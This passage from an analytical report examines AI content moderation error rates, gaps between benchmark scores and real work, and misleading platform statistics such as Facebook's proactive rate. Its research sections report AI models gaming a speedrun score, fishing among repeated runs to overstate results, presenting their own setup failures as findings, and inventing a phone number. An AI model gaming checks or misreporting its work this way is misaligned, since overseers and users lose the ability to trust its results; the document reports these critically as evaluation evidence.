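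The strongest argument for automation that doesn't depend on its accuracy is that moderation harms the people who do it. Kevin planned to leave after four years, and said of himself and his colleagues, "We are depressed. Real depression." TikTok reported that its human moderators removed 60 per cent fewer shocking or graphic videos as software took on more of them. This suggests that their exposure fell, although the figure doesn't count videos they watched and decided to leave up. Software can also protect moderators without replacing them, for example by showing upsetting images in black and white.

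AI moderation is much cheaper than human review, at least for short posts. In the Twitter simulation described earlier, a reviewer paid $20 an hour read 100 tweets an hour, which works out to 20 cents per tweet. Majumdar and colleagues paid about one cent per post to have Gemini apply Bluesky's full policy. Even at $2 an hour, human review would cost two cents per tweet. The comparison leaves out the cost of managing reviewers, checking the software and handling appeals. According to the Financial Times's sources, the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company says its reason is quality.

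Some of the savings could pay for better human review of fewer posts. Roblox, a gaming platform, says moderating all its text and speech by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock. For platforms of this size, the realistic alternative to more AI is usually to divide the work differently between software and people.

In a fair test, people and software would review the same randomly chosen posts, with the same rules and the same surrounding conversation. Experienced reviewers would then judge both sets of decisions without knowing which came from software. The results would include wrongful removals and missed violations for each language and type of rule. Testing people and software together would also be useful, because they may make different mistakes. Roblox says it deploys AI only when both its precision and its recall are significantly higher than those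 of humans. That is the right kind of standard, but a company that sets its own test can make it easier to pass.

### Appeals and reversals in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, users can challenge a moderation decision through the platform or take it to an independent settlement body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed nearly 50 million, or 30 per cent, of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

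These 50 million reversals are conceded mistakes, and they matter a great deal to the people affected. But the 30 per cent reversal rate on appeal can overstate the share of moderation decisions that are mistaken, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Suppose that a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 30 per cent of the users with wrongful removals appeal and 5 per cent of the others do, the platform will receive 30 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If it judged every appeal correctly, it would reverse 40 per cent of them, although only 10 per cent of its removals were wrong. It would also not learn of the other 70 mistakes, because those users did not appeal.

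The 52 per cent figure comes from an even smaller group of users, those determined enough to take a dispute outside the platform. It is good evidence that platforms make mistakes that independent reviewers can recognise, but not of how common those mistakes are.

The reversals also don't show how many of the mistakes were AI's. Software, a person or both may have made the original decision, and a platform may reverse itself because a user supplies new information. Working out AI's share would require knowing how each decision was made and how often users appealed each kind. The EU's public database records whether a decision was automated, but some of its entries are hard to believe. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram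 reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, though it made them almost instantly.

### The error rates that platforms disclose

EU law also requires large platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. The first three columns of figures in the table are the platforms' own, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them. The last is a calculation of how common violations must have been among the items assessed. If a is accuracy, P precision and r recall, that share is

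(1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/P)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
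| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

The platforms were evidently measuring different things. On Pinterest, TikTok and X, violations would have made up most of the items assessed, which cannot be true of ordinary uploads. If 96 per cent of TikTok's items were violations, flagging every item would give a precision of 0.96, only slightly below the 0.976 it reported.

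Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of nearly 0.90 or more. The figures may be averages over countries, since Snapchat reported its results by country instead of by language. YouTube's recall would mean that its software found about one violation in 670, and a system that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy. An unusual definition of recall or a reporting error seems more likely than such poor performance.

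Facebook's figures are more believable and less flattering. Its software would have missed nearly half of the violations, though users or reviewers may have caught some of them. The software's accuracy still rounds to 100 per cent because violations were so rare. Its precision in the EU was 0.96, higher than the roughly 0.90 that Meta reported worldwide, but the worldwide estimate also covers decisions by people.

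TikTok has automated more of its decisions than the other platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that it marked 91 per cent of its decisions in the EU database as fully automated. In its own report, TikTok counted 259 million actions in six months against posts that it had itself found to breach its terms. If its precision of 97.6 per cent applied to all of them, about 6.2 million would have been mistakes. The EU database contains only 169 million such actions, which would lower this rough estimate to 4.1 million.

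## The same gap in programming, research, medicine and business

Moderation software has to deal with rare violations, changing language and disputed rules. Few other kinds of work combine all three, but AI systems often do worse at other kinds of work too than their benchmark scores suggest.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in real open-source programs. An AI agent changes the code to fix each problem and gets credit if the program then passes automatic tests. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 per cent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes this score as close to the practical maximum, since every benchmark contains some errors, and treats SWE-bench as a reliable guide to general coding ability.

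In real projects, maintainers read proposed changes and decide which to accept, and they require more than passing tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

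To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent would be adjusted to 50 per cent. Adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

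Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes the code harder to read and modify later. Code quality of this kind is hard to test automatically, so test scores can rise without much practical benefit. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many more changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose.

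The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result may not hold for models that score over 90 per cent. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study is strong evidence that SWE-bench scores overstated how much usable code agents produced unaided, but weak evidence about what they could produce with feedback.

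### Trials of programmers' productivity

METR has also measured whether AI saves programmers time on their own projects. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took longer with AI, although the developers believed it was speeding them up. METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025.

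| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off people who expected to lose time.

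Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. All ten would take 65 hours without AI and 47 with it, a saving of 28 per cent. If the developer leaves out the last task, the trial will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed METR's data for signs of this. The overall time saving was 6 per cent, but it was 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, so the tasks that nobody submitted are a serious problem, and the re-analysis could not recover them.

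Surveys give much larger figures. In a survey by METR (2026), the median answers were that AI made respondents three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before.

The latest follow-up avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot is good evidence that newer models help people more on a task with a clear score, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or whether the improvement extends to work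 without a score.

Records of finished work also suggest that the benefits have grown. Epoch AI, a research group, studied the code that contributors added to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's accepted changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, and a change can be large without being valuable. But each change was good enough for a working product, which a SWE-bench solution need not be.

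### Rewriting large programs

The gap is much smaller when programmers want a new version of something that already works. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of this work with a team's support and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

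These projects were far larger than any SWE-bench problem, so size alone doesn't explain where agents fail. A rewrite starts with a working program, which already shows most of what the new one should do. Engineers can run the existing tests on the new version and compare its behaviour with the old one's. Someone designing a new product has no existing program to check against and has to find out what users want.

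Even rewriting existing software can go wrong where there are few tests. Kapoor and colleagues describe a Cloudflare engineer who used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, on different foundations. The AI cost $1,100, and according to the first announcement, the new version covered 94 per cent of the original. Later analysts found persistent security weaknesses and doubted that the method would work as well in areas of software without the extensive tests and tools available for this project, which people had spent years building.

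### AI research

Some AI research has a score that agents can try to improve. In one contest, the score is how quickly they can train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds with a new technique. Fable also exploited weaknesses in the scoring, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade its work to separate the real improvement from the exploits.

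Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a much larger test of this kind, with 18 models and 153 runs, some of which lasted eight days. Agents have beaten human experts at such contests. But Prime Intellect's researchers were not confident that methods found this way would work at larger scale or that anyone would use them to train real models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a better way to train language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. It compared their results with those of a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

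On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. But it also made training much slower, and the researchers lowered the figure to 15 per cent after adjusting for this and leaving out gains from outside the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help at all.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from those that happened to score highest. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average without any real improvement. Their reasoning records show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model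 in training).

Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but they also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. So coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

This is a high standard, because the human method was good enough to publish. Many researchers with the same budget would presumably have failed to match it, though Epoch did not test any. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a successful invention, but it covers only one invention and doesn't show that the models were worse than a typical researcher.

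Research is even harder to score when the question is open. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

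An agent can improve a score by trying many small changes, but this doesn't help it choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it, or recognise when to abandon an approach and start again. The original authors were well placed to judge this, but they may have favoured approaches like their own, and two papers are a very small sample.

Some of the failures had little to do with open-endedness. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request an AI review and how long the paper could be. A length limit is easy to check, so developers could train agents to follow it.

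Agents may greatly speed up research before they can do it alone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. It is unclear how far the estimate applies to messier work.

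Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In an earlier evaluation, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but considered it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

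### Medical advice

In medicine, the clearest evidence comes from testing the same models with and without ordinary users. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical cases and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some people used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

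| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group on either question. A model working alone received the full description of the case, but a model in conversation had only what the user chose to mention. The user then had to work out which parts of its reply mattered. Someone with a severe headache may not know that a stiff neck is important, so may never mention it.

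The models were from 2024 and the patients were imaginary, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens when a sick person consults a current chatbot. Still, the trial shows that asking better questions and explaining the answer more clearly could have improved the results far more than better medical knowledge. The models recognised nearly all of the conditions when they had the facts, so better knowledge could have added only about five percentage points.

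Moderation has a similar problem, since someone has to give the model the context it needs, and a reviewer may misunderstand or ignore the model's advice.

### Office work and freelance projects

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the models by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

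Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, and the missing 35 per cent may be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its test runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, which someone who read only the report could easily have believed.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. For example, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, but the model still produced a chart cluttered with information, while a designer given the same task made a simple one.

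New models appeared within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard. The two had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so this is a direct example of benchmark leaders falling short at work.

The test also understates what AI has taken over. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If researchers keep replacing the tasks that AI can do, the average score may stay low even as AI does a growing share of the job.

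Other tests of paid work use stricter scoring. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues gives its first results, from 2025. The best agent automated 2.5 per cent of the projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7 per cent. In about 46 per cent of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in another 36 per cent the files were incomplete or unusable. These scores are weak evidence about current agents because the ones tested are too old.

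PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed about one in four tasks on a newer benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. This is not necessarily worse than the 65 per cent at Epoch, because an agent can meet most of the requirements for every task without completing any task.

Professional work can also require raising issues the client did not ask about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax work and gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that both dates met the residence condition for a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the condition around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. A benchmark that scored only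 the answer to Anna's question would have given the agent full marks.

Surge AI sells data and services for training AI, so it benefits if companies believe their models need more training of this kind. The example still fairly illustrates the difference between answering a question and looking after a client.

### Running a shop and publishing an app

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Kapoor and colleagues report that it lost nearly all its revenue because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts.

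A second phase used newer models in several locations, and Anthropic reported that the business made a profit every week. But journalists at the Wall Street Journal, whose office had one of the shops, talked the agent into giving everything away. In a third phase, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna chooses the products, designs the brand and hires human staff.

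Profit is easy to measure, so the shop's goal was clearer than the goal of most content moderation. But customers could adapt, trying one story after another until the agent gave them a discount, much as users reword a post until a filter lets it through. A week of profit from ordinary customers did not show how the shop would do against people trying to exploit it.

Agents can also succeed at messy tasks. In the 2026 App Store trial mentioned earlier, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to make and publish a simple breathing-exercise app. Within 45 minutes, the agent wrote the app, put a privacy policy on the web, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later.

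The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it, so one of the researchers had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The researchers stepped in four other times, but only because Apple's rules required a person or because their own set-up had failed.

The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost about $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour without being told to. Setup had taken the researchers about eight hours and another $50, but someone publishing thousands of apps would have to do this only once.

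This was a success in a setting that the researchers did not control. The result was also unusually clear, since Apple either publishes an app or does not. Apple's review let through the remaining faults, including a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted picture in the store listing. Apple raised no objections, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would have handled criticism well.

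### Average success and reliability

One published app is little evidence that a system is reliable, meaning that it succeeds consistently when a task is repeated or slightly changed. Kapoor and colleagues, several of whom had studied reliability separately, report that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one always succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 20, while another has an 80 per cent chance of success at every task. Both average 80 per cent. If each does every task five times, the consistent agent will succeed all five times on 80 tasks, and the erratic one on only about 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). People can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent, but they have to check everything the erratic one does.

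Small weaknesses matter much more in long tasks. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 82 per cent. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes can do better, as the app experiment shows.

People are unreliable too, as the maintainers' verdicts on already accepted changes showed. A company should therefore compare an agent with the people who do the job now, both on reliability and on how easily someone else can catch their mistakes.

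### Where the gap has narrowed

AI models have improved very quickly on some tasks that a program can score. When METR ran its first developer trial in early 2025, the best models solved 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench problems. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months in 2026, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

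Results in less structured work have improved too, though they are harder to compare.

| Work | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own projects | 19% slower with AI, early 2025 | Probably faster with AI, late 2025, by an unknown amount |
| Tasks at Epoch AI | Failed all three, February 2026 | Up to 65% of requirements met on 11 other tasks, October 2026; one chart task partly automated |
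| Running a small shop | Lost nearly all its revenue | Made a weekly profit, but journalists got the stock for free |

It is less clear that benchmark scores have become a better guide to these results. In METR's study of SWE-bench, maintainers' approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the gap was growing. But the difference shrank to about 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. AI can become much more useful at work while the gap stays the same, because scores are rising too.

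AI generally does best where the results are easy to check. It did well on the computer-checked proofs in mathematics and the large rewrites, which were very difficult but had dependable checks. Its results were weak in choosing research questions and designing clear graphics, which are harder to check. The pattern could have other causes, since tasks without a clear check often need more context too. Researchers also chose most of these examples individually, so the examples are not a fair sample of all work.

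Models can still fail when a task has a score, as they did on Epoch's test of inventing a training method. Each attempt took hours of expensive computing, and chance could make a useless method look good. The contest on CIFAR-10 gave a result in about two seconds, which let an agent try many more ideas. This fits Jason Wei's proposal that AI improves fastest where checks are quick, cheap and closely tied to quality. Fable's attempts to cheat show that a quick check must also be hard to fool.

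If the same pattern holds in moderation, AI should improve fastest on rules that reviewers can apply quickly and consistently, such as bans on nudity, and more slowly on satire or local insults.

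## What demonstrations and headline figures leave out

A demonstration, such as an AI agent publishing an app in Apple's App Store, proves that something can happen. To estimate how often it happens, someone has to choose the attempts in advance and count the failures. A percentage can also mislead readers who don't know what it is a percentage of.

### One good take

Suppose a company films five attempts at a task and publishes the best one. If the system succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

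1 − (1 − 0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.99

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The film would look much the same whether the system worked 60 or 99 per cent of the time, so a viewer who first thought these two rates equally likely should still think so afterwards. If the company had promised to publish a single attempt whatever the result, a success would raise the probability of the 99 per cent rate from 50 to 62 per cent, and a failure would cut it to about 2 per cent.

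Showing that a system is very reliable takes many attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 tries, evaluators would need to see about 300 successes in a row.

Sometimes one success is enough evidence. If a burglar opens a bank's new lock once, the bank needs a better lock, even if the burglar's next ten attempts fail.

### First steps and wider ability

A demonstration can also mislead people about what else a system can do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised what he called the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. This is the belief that AI research has been on a continuous path towards general intelligence since it began, so any improvement in a program counts as progress. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer,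 who compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes Dreyfus's observation from the 1960s that AI research tended to have dramatic early successes followed by "sudden unexpected difficulties". He already saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing and pattern recognition.

People can overestimate AI because they expect software that performs a task well to have the competence a person would have. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, gives an example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He describes software that correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that could also point to the baby, and would notice if someone had made the picture by gluing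 together parts of different babies. The software of the time could do neither.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), Brooks wrote that we use "cues from how a person performs any particular task" to estimate their other abilities (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This usually works for people but can fail badly for software. A human moderator who recognises an attack containing a slur would probably recognise the same attack without the slur, but Twitch's filter often did not.

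However, some early demonstrations were early signs of wider ability. Mitchell lists the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as systems that people had described as steps towards more general AI. Deep Blue's skill stayed confined to chess, but developers extended the approach behind GPT-3 to build language models that can write software, prove theorems and apply a moderation policy they have never seen before. In moderation, Willner's quick trial of GPT-4 in 2022 was a demonstration judged by one person, and within four years language models were handling about half of Meta's human review requests.

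GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task without separate training for each, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Breadth is a reason to expect a system to do well on new tasks, although it doesn't show how well. Dreyfus's argument shows that a first success doesn't guarantee another, but it can't rule another out. A long run of successes with the same method is much better evidence that more will follow than the first success was.

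### What Facebook claimed

In April 2018, the US Senate questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about privacy, election interference and harmful posts. He mentioned AI about 23 times in five hours, according to *Mark Zuckerberg believes AI will fix Facebook, but he can't say how*, a Washington Post analysis published in the South China Morning Post. He said that in the long term AI would be "the scalable way" to find and remove most harmful content.

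Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A sneak peek into the book* that Mark Zuckerberg's answer to every content moderation problem was that AI would take care of it. This is a little unfair to his comments on hate speech. In the U.S. Congress transcript, he calls it one of the hardest problems because it depends on nuances of language. He was optimistic that AI could handle some of these nuances within five to ten years, but said that "today, we are just not there".

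He was more confident about terrorist propaganda. He said that 99 per cent of the Islamic State and al-Qaida content Facebook took down was flagged by AI before any person saw it. The next day, he told a House committee that AI could identify and take down 99 per cent of such content "in our system", as Kissane reports in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*. The second claim was much stronger because it covered all such content on Facebook, including whatever the company had missed, rather than only the content it had removed.

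Facebook published the same kind of figure for hate speech. Its proactive rate is the share of the violations it acted on that it found before a user reported them. The rate was 23.6 per cent in late 2017 and about 95 per cent in 2020, according to *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* by Kantor, a product manager at the company. By October 2021 it was over 97 per cent, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* by Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity.

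A post counts towards the proactive rate if Facebook finds it before a user reports it, even if a human reviewer then makes the decision. Kantor explained that Facebook often sent the more nuanced cases to reviewers. Zuckerberg described the rate in stronger terms when he told Congress in March 2021 that more than 95 per cent of Facebook's hate speech removals were "done by an AI and not by a person". Feerst (2022), in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, takes this to mean that software both judged the posts and removed them, but the rate does not show that.

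### What the leaked documents estimated

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left in 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In one, they accused Facebook of misleading investors about hate speech and quoted employees' estimates of how much of it the company acted on.

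In a 2019 post, which Gizmodo dates to September, an employee wrote that Facebook took action against about 2 per cent of hate speech, and that without a major change of strategy it would struggle to get beyond 10 to 20 per cent in the short to medium term. In March 2021, other employees estimated that Facebook deleted less than 5 per cent of hate speech. They called this optimistic, because more rigorous estimates had been closer to 3 per cent. They put the figure for violence and incitement at about 0.6 per cent. In Afghanistan, Facebook acted on 0.23 per cent of hate speech.

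Accounts of the documents disagree about whether the main estimates count posts or views. The complaint, as quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, refers to hate speech "posted to Facebook", which suggests posts. But The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters reviewed the documents, wrote that Facebook's automated systems removed posts that generated 3 to 5 per cent of the views of hate speech (the opening of its article appears in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*). The two measures can differ greatly, because a few viral posts may account for most of the views.

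Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the estimate covered only automatic removals. In a Bloomberg report published by Daily Maverick, he said it left out posts that human reviewers removed and posts that Facebook demoted so that fewer people saw them. If so, Facebook acted on more than 5 per cent of hate speech. But the employees who wrote the 2021 memo also said "we miss 95% of violating hate speech", which is hard to reconcile with a large number of human removals.

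### How both figures can be true

In *Cross-checking Facebook*, Rochefort and Rogoff (2021) call Facebook's public and internal figures "not technically contradictory", but they accuse the company of a long-standing habit of leaving out important information.

Suppose that users publish 1,000 hateful posts. Facebook removes 50 of them, and finds 48 of those before anyone reports them:

proactive rate = 48 / 50 = 96%

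removal rate = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

The proactive rate does not count the 950 posts that Facebook misses. It would still be 96 per cent if Facebook missed 10 posts or 10 million, so it does not measure recall.

The proactive rate can even rise because moderation has got worse. In these invented cases, users always publish 1,000 hateful posts:

| Case | Removed before a report | Removed after a report | Proactive rate | Removal rate |
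|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers handle many reports | 48 | 52 | 48% | 10% |
| Reviewers handle few reports | 48 | 2 | 96% | 5% |
| Software finds ten times as many | 480 | 20 | 96% | 50% |

If Facebook neglected users' reports, its proactive rate would double without any improvement in the software, while the number of posts it removed would fall by half. Something like this seems to have happened in 2019. According to Fox Business, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The documents showed that this "inflated the apparent success of the technology" in its public statistics.

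This probably explains only part of the rise from 23.6 to 97 per cent, since Facebook also improved its software during those years. But nobody could tell from the proactive rate how much of the rise came from better software and how much from handling fewer complaints.

### Whether prevalence is the better measure

Rosen responded to the leaks by saying that Facebook should be judged on prevalence, the share of all views that go to hate speech. He put it at 0.05 per cent, down by almost half in nine months. He acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and said the company had consistently called prevalence its most important measure.

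Facebook estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of the content people have seen in different languages and regions. It counts views because one post may reach a handful of people and another millions. Prevalence is a better measure of how much hate speech people see than the proactive rate, because it includes the posts that Facebook missed and the company can't improve it by ignoring complaints. It also reflects the effect of demoting a post, which Facebook may do when its software is not certain enough to remove it. Rosen argued that a lower threshold for removal would harm people who describe their own experience of hate speech or condemn it.

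A low prevalence of hate speech doesn't show that Facebook's software is good at finding it, because people may simply post little of it. If the posts Facebook removed would otherwise have attracted 5 per cent of all views of hate speech, prevalence without those removals would have been about 0.053 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent (0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053). Removals would then explain very little of the low figure. Demotion might explain much more, but Facebook declined to tell Bloomberg what percentage of hate speech it demoted.

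Prevalence can also fall for reasons unrelated to moderation. If people watched twice as many harmless videos and saw the same amount of hate speech, prevalence would fall by almost half. Rosen credited Facebook's improved AI with a significant part of the fall. This is plausible, but the fall alone can't confirm it.

An average over all users does not show how unevenly they encounter hate speech. At a prevalence of 0.05 per cent, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see a hateful one about every ten days. If a tenth of users saw all the hateful posts, each would see one a day, and prevalence would be the same. Facebook's global average was therefore a poor guide to Afghanistan, where the company's employees called the rate of action "worryingly low".

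Prevalence was a good measure of how much hate speech the average user saw. Zuckerberg had used the proactive rate to show how well AI was dealing with hate speech, but for that Facebook would have had to publish recall and precision, preferably for each language.

### Who benefits from exaggeration

Platforms have a financial reason to believe in automated moderation and to want others to believe in it. Feerst suggests that saving a few billion dollars a year on moderation could turn a platform from "a terrible idea to a possible money maker". Reviewing hate speech complaints cost Facebook about $104 million a year in 2019, according to Bloomberg. This was only about 0.15 per cent of its revenue, but an internal report said the spending had begun to add up to "real money".

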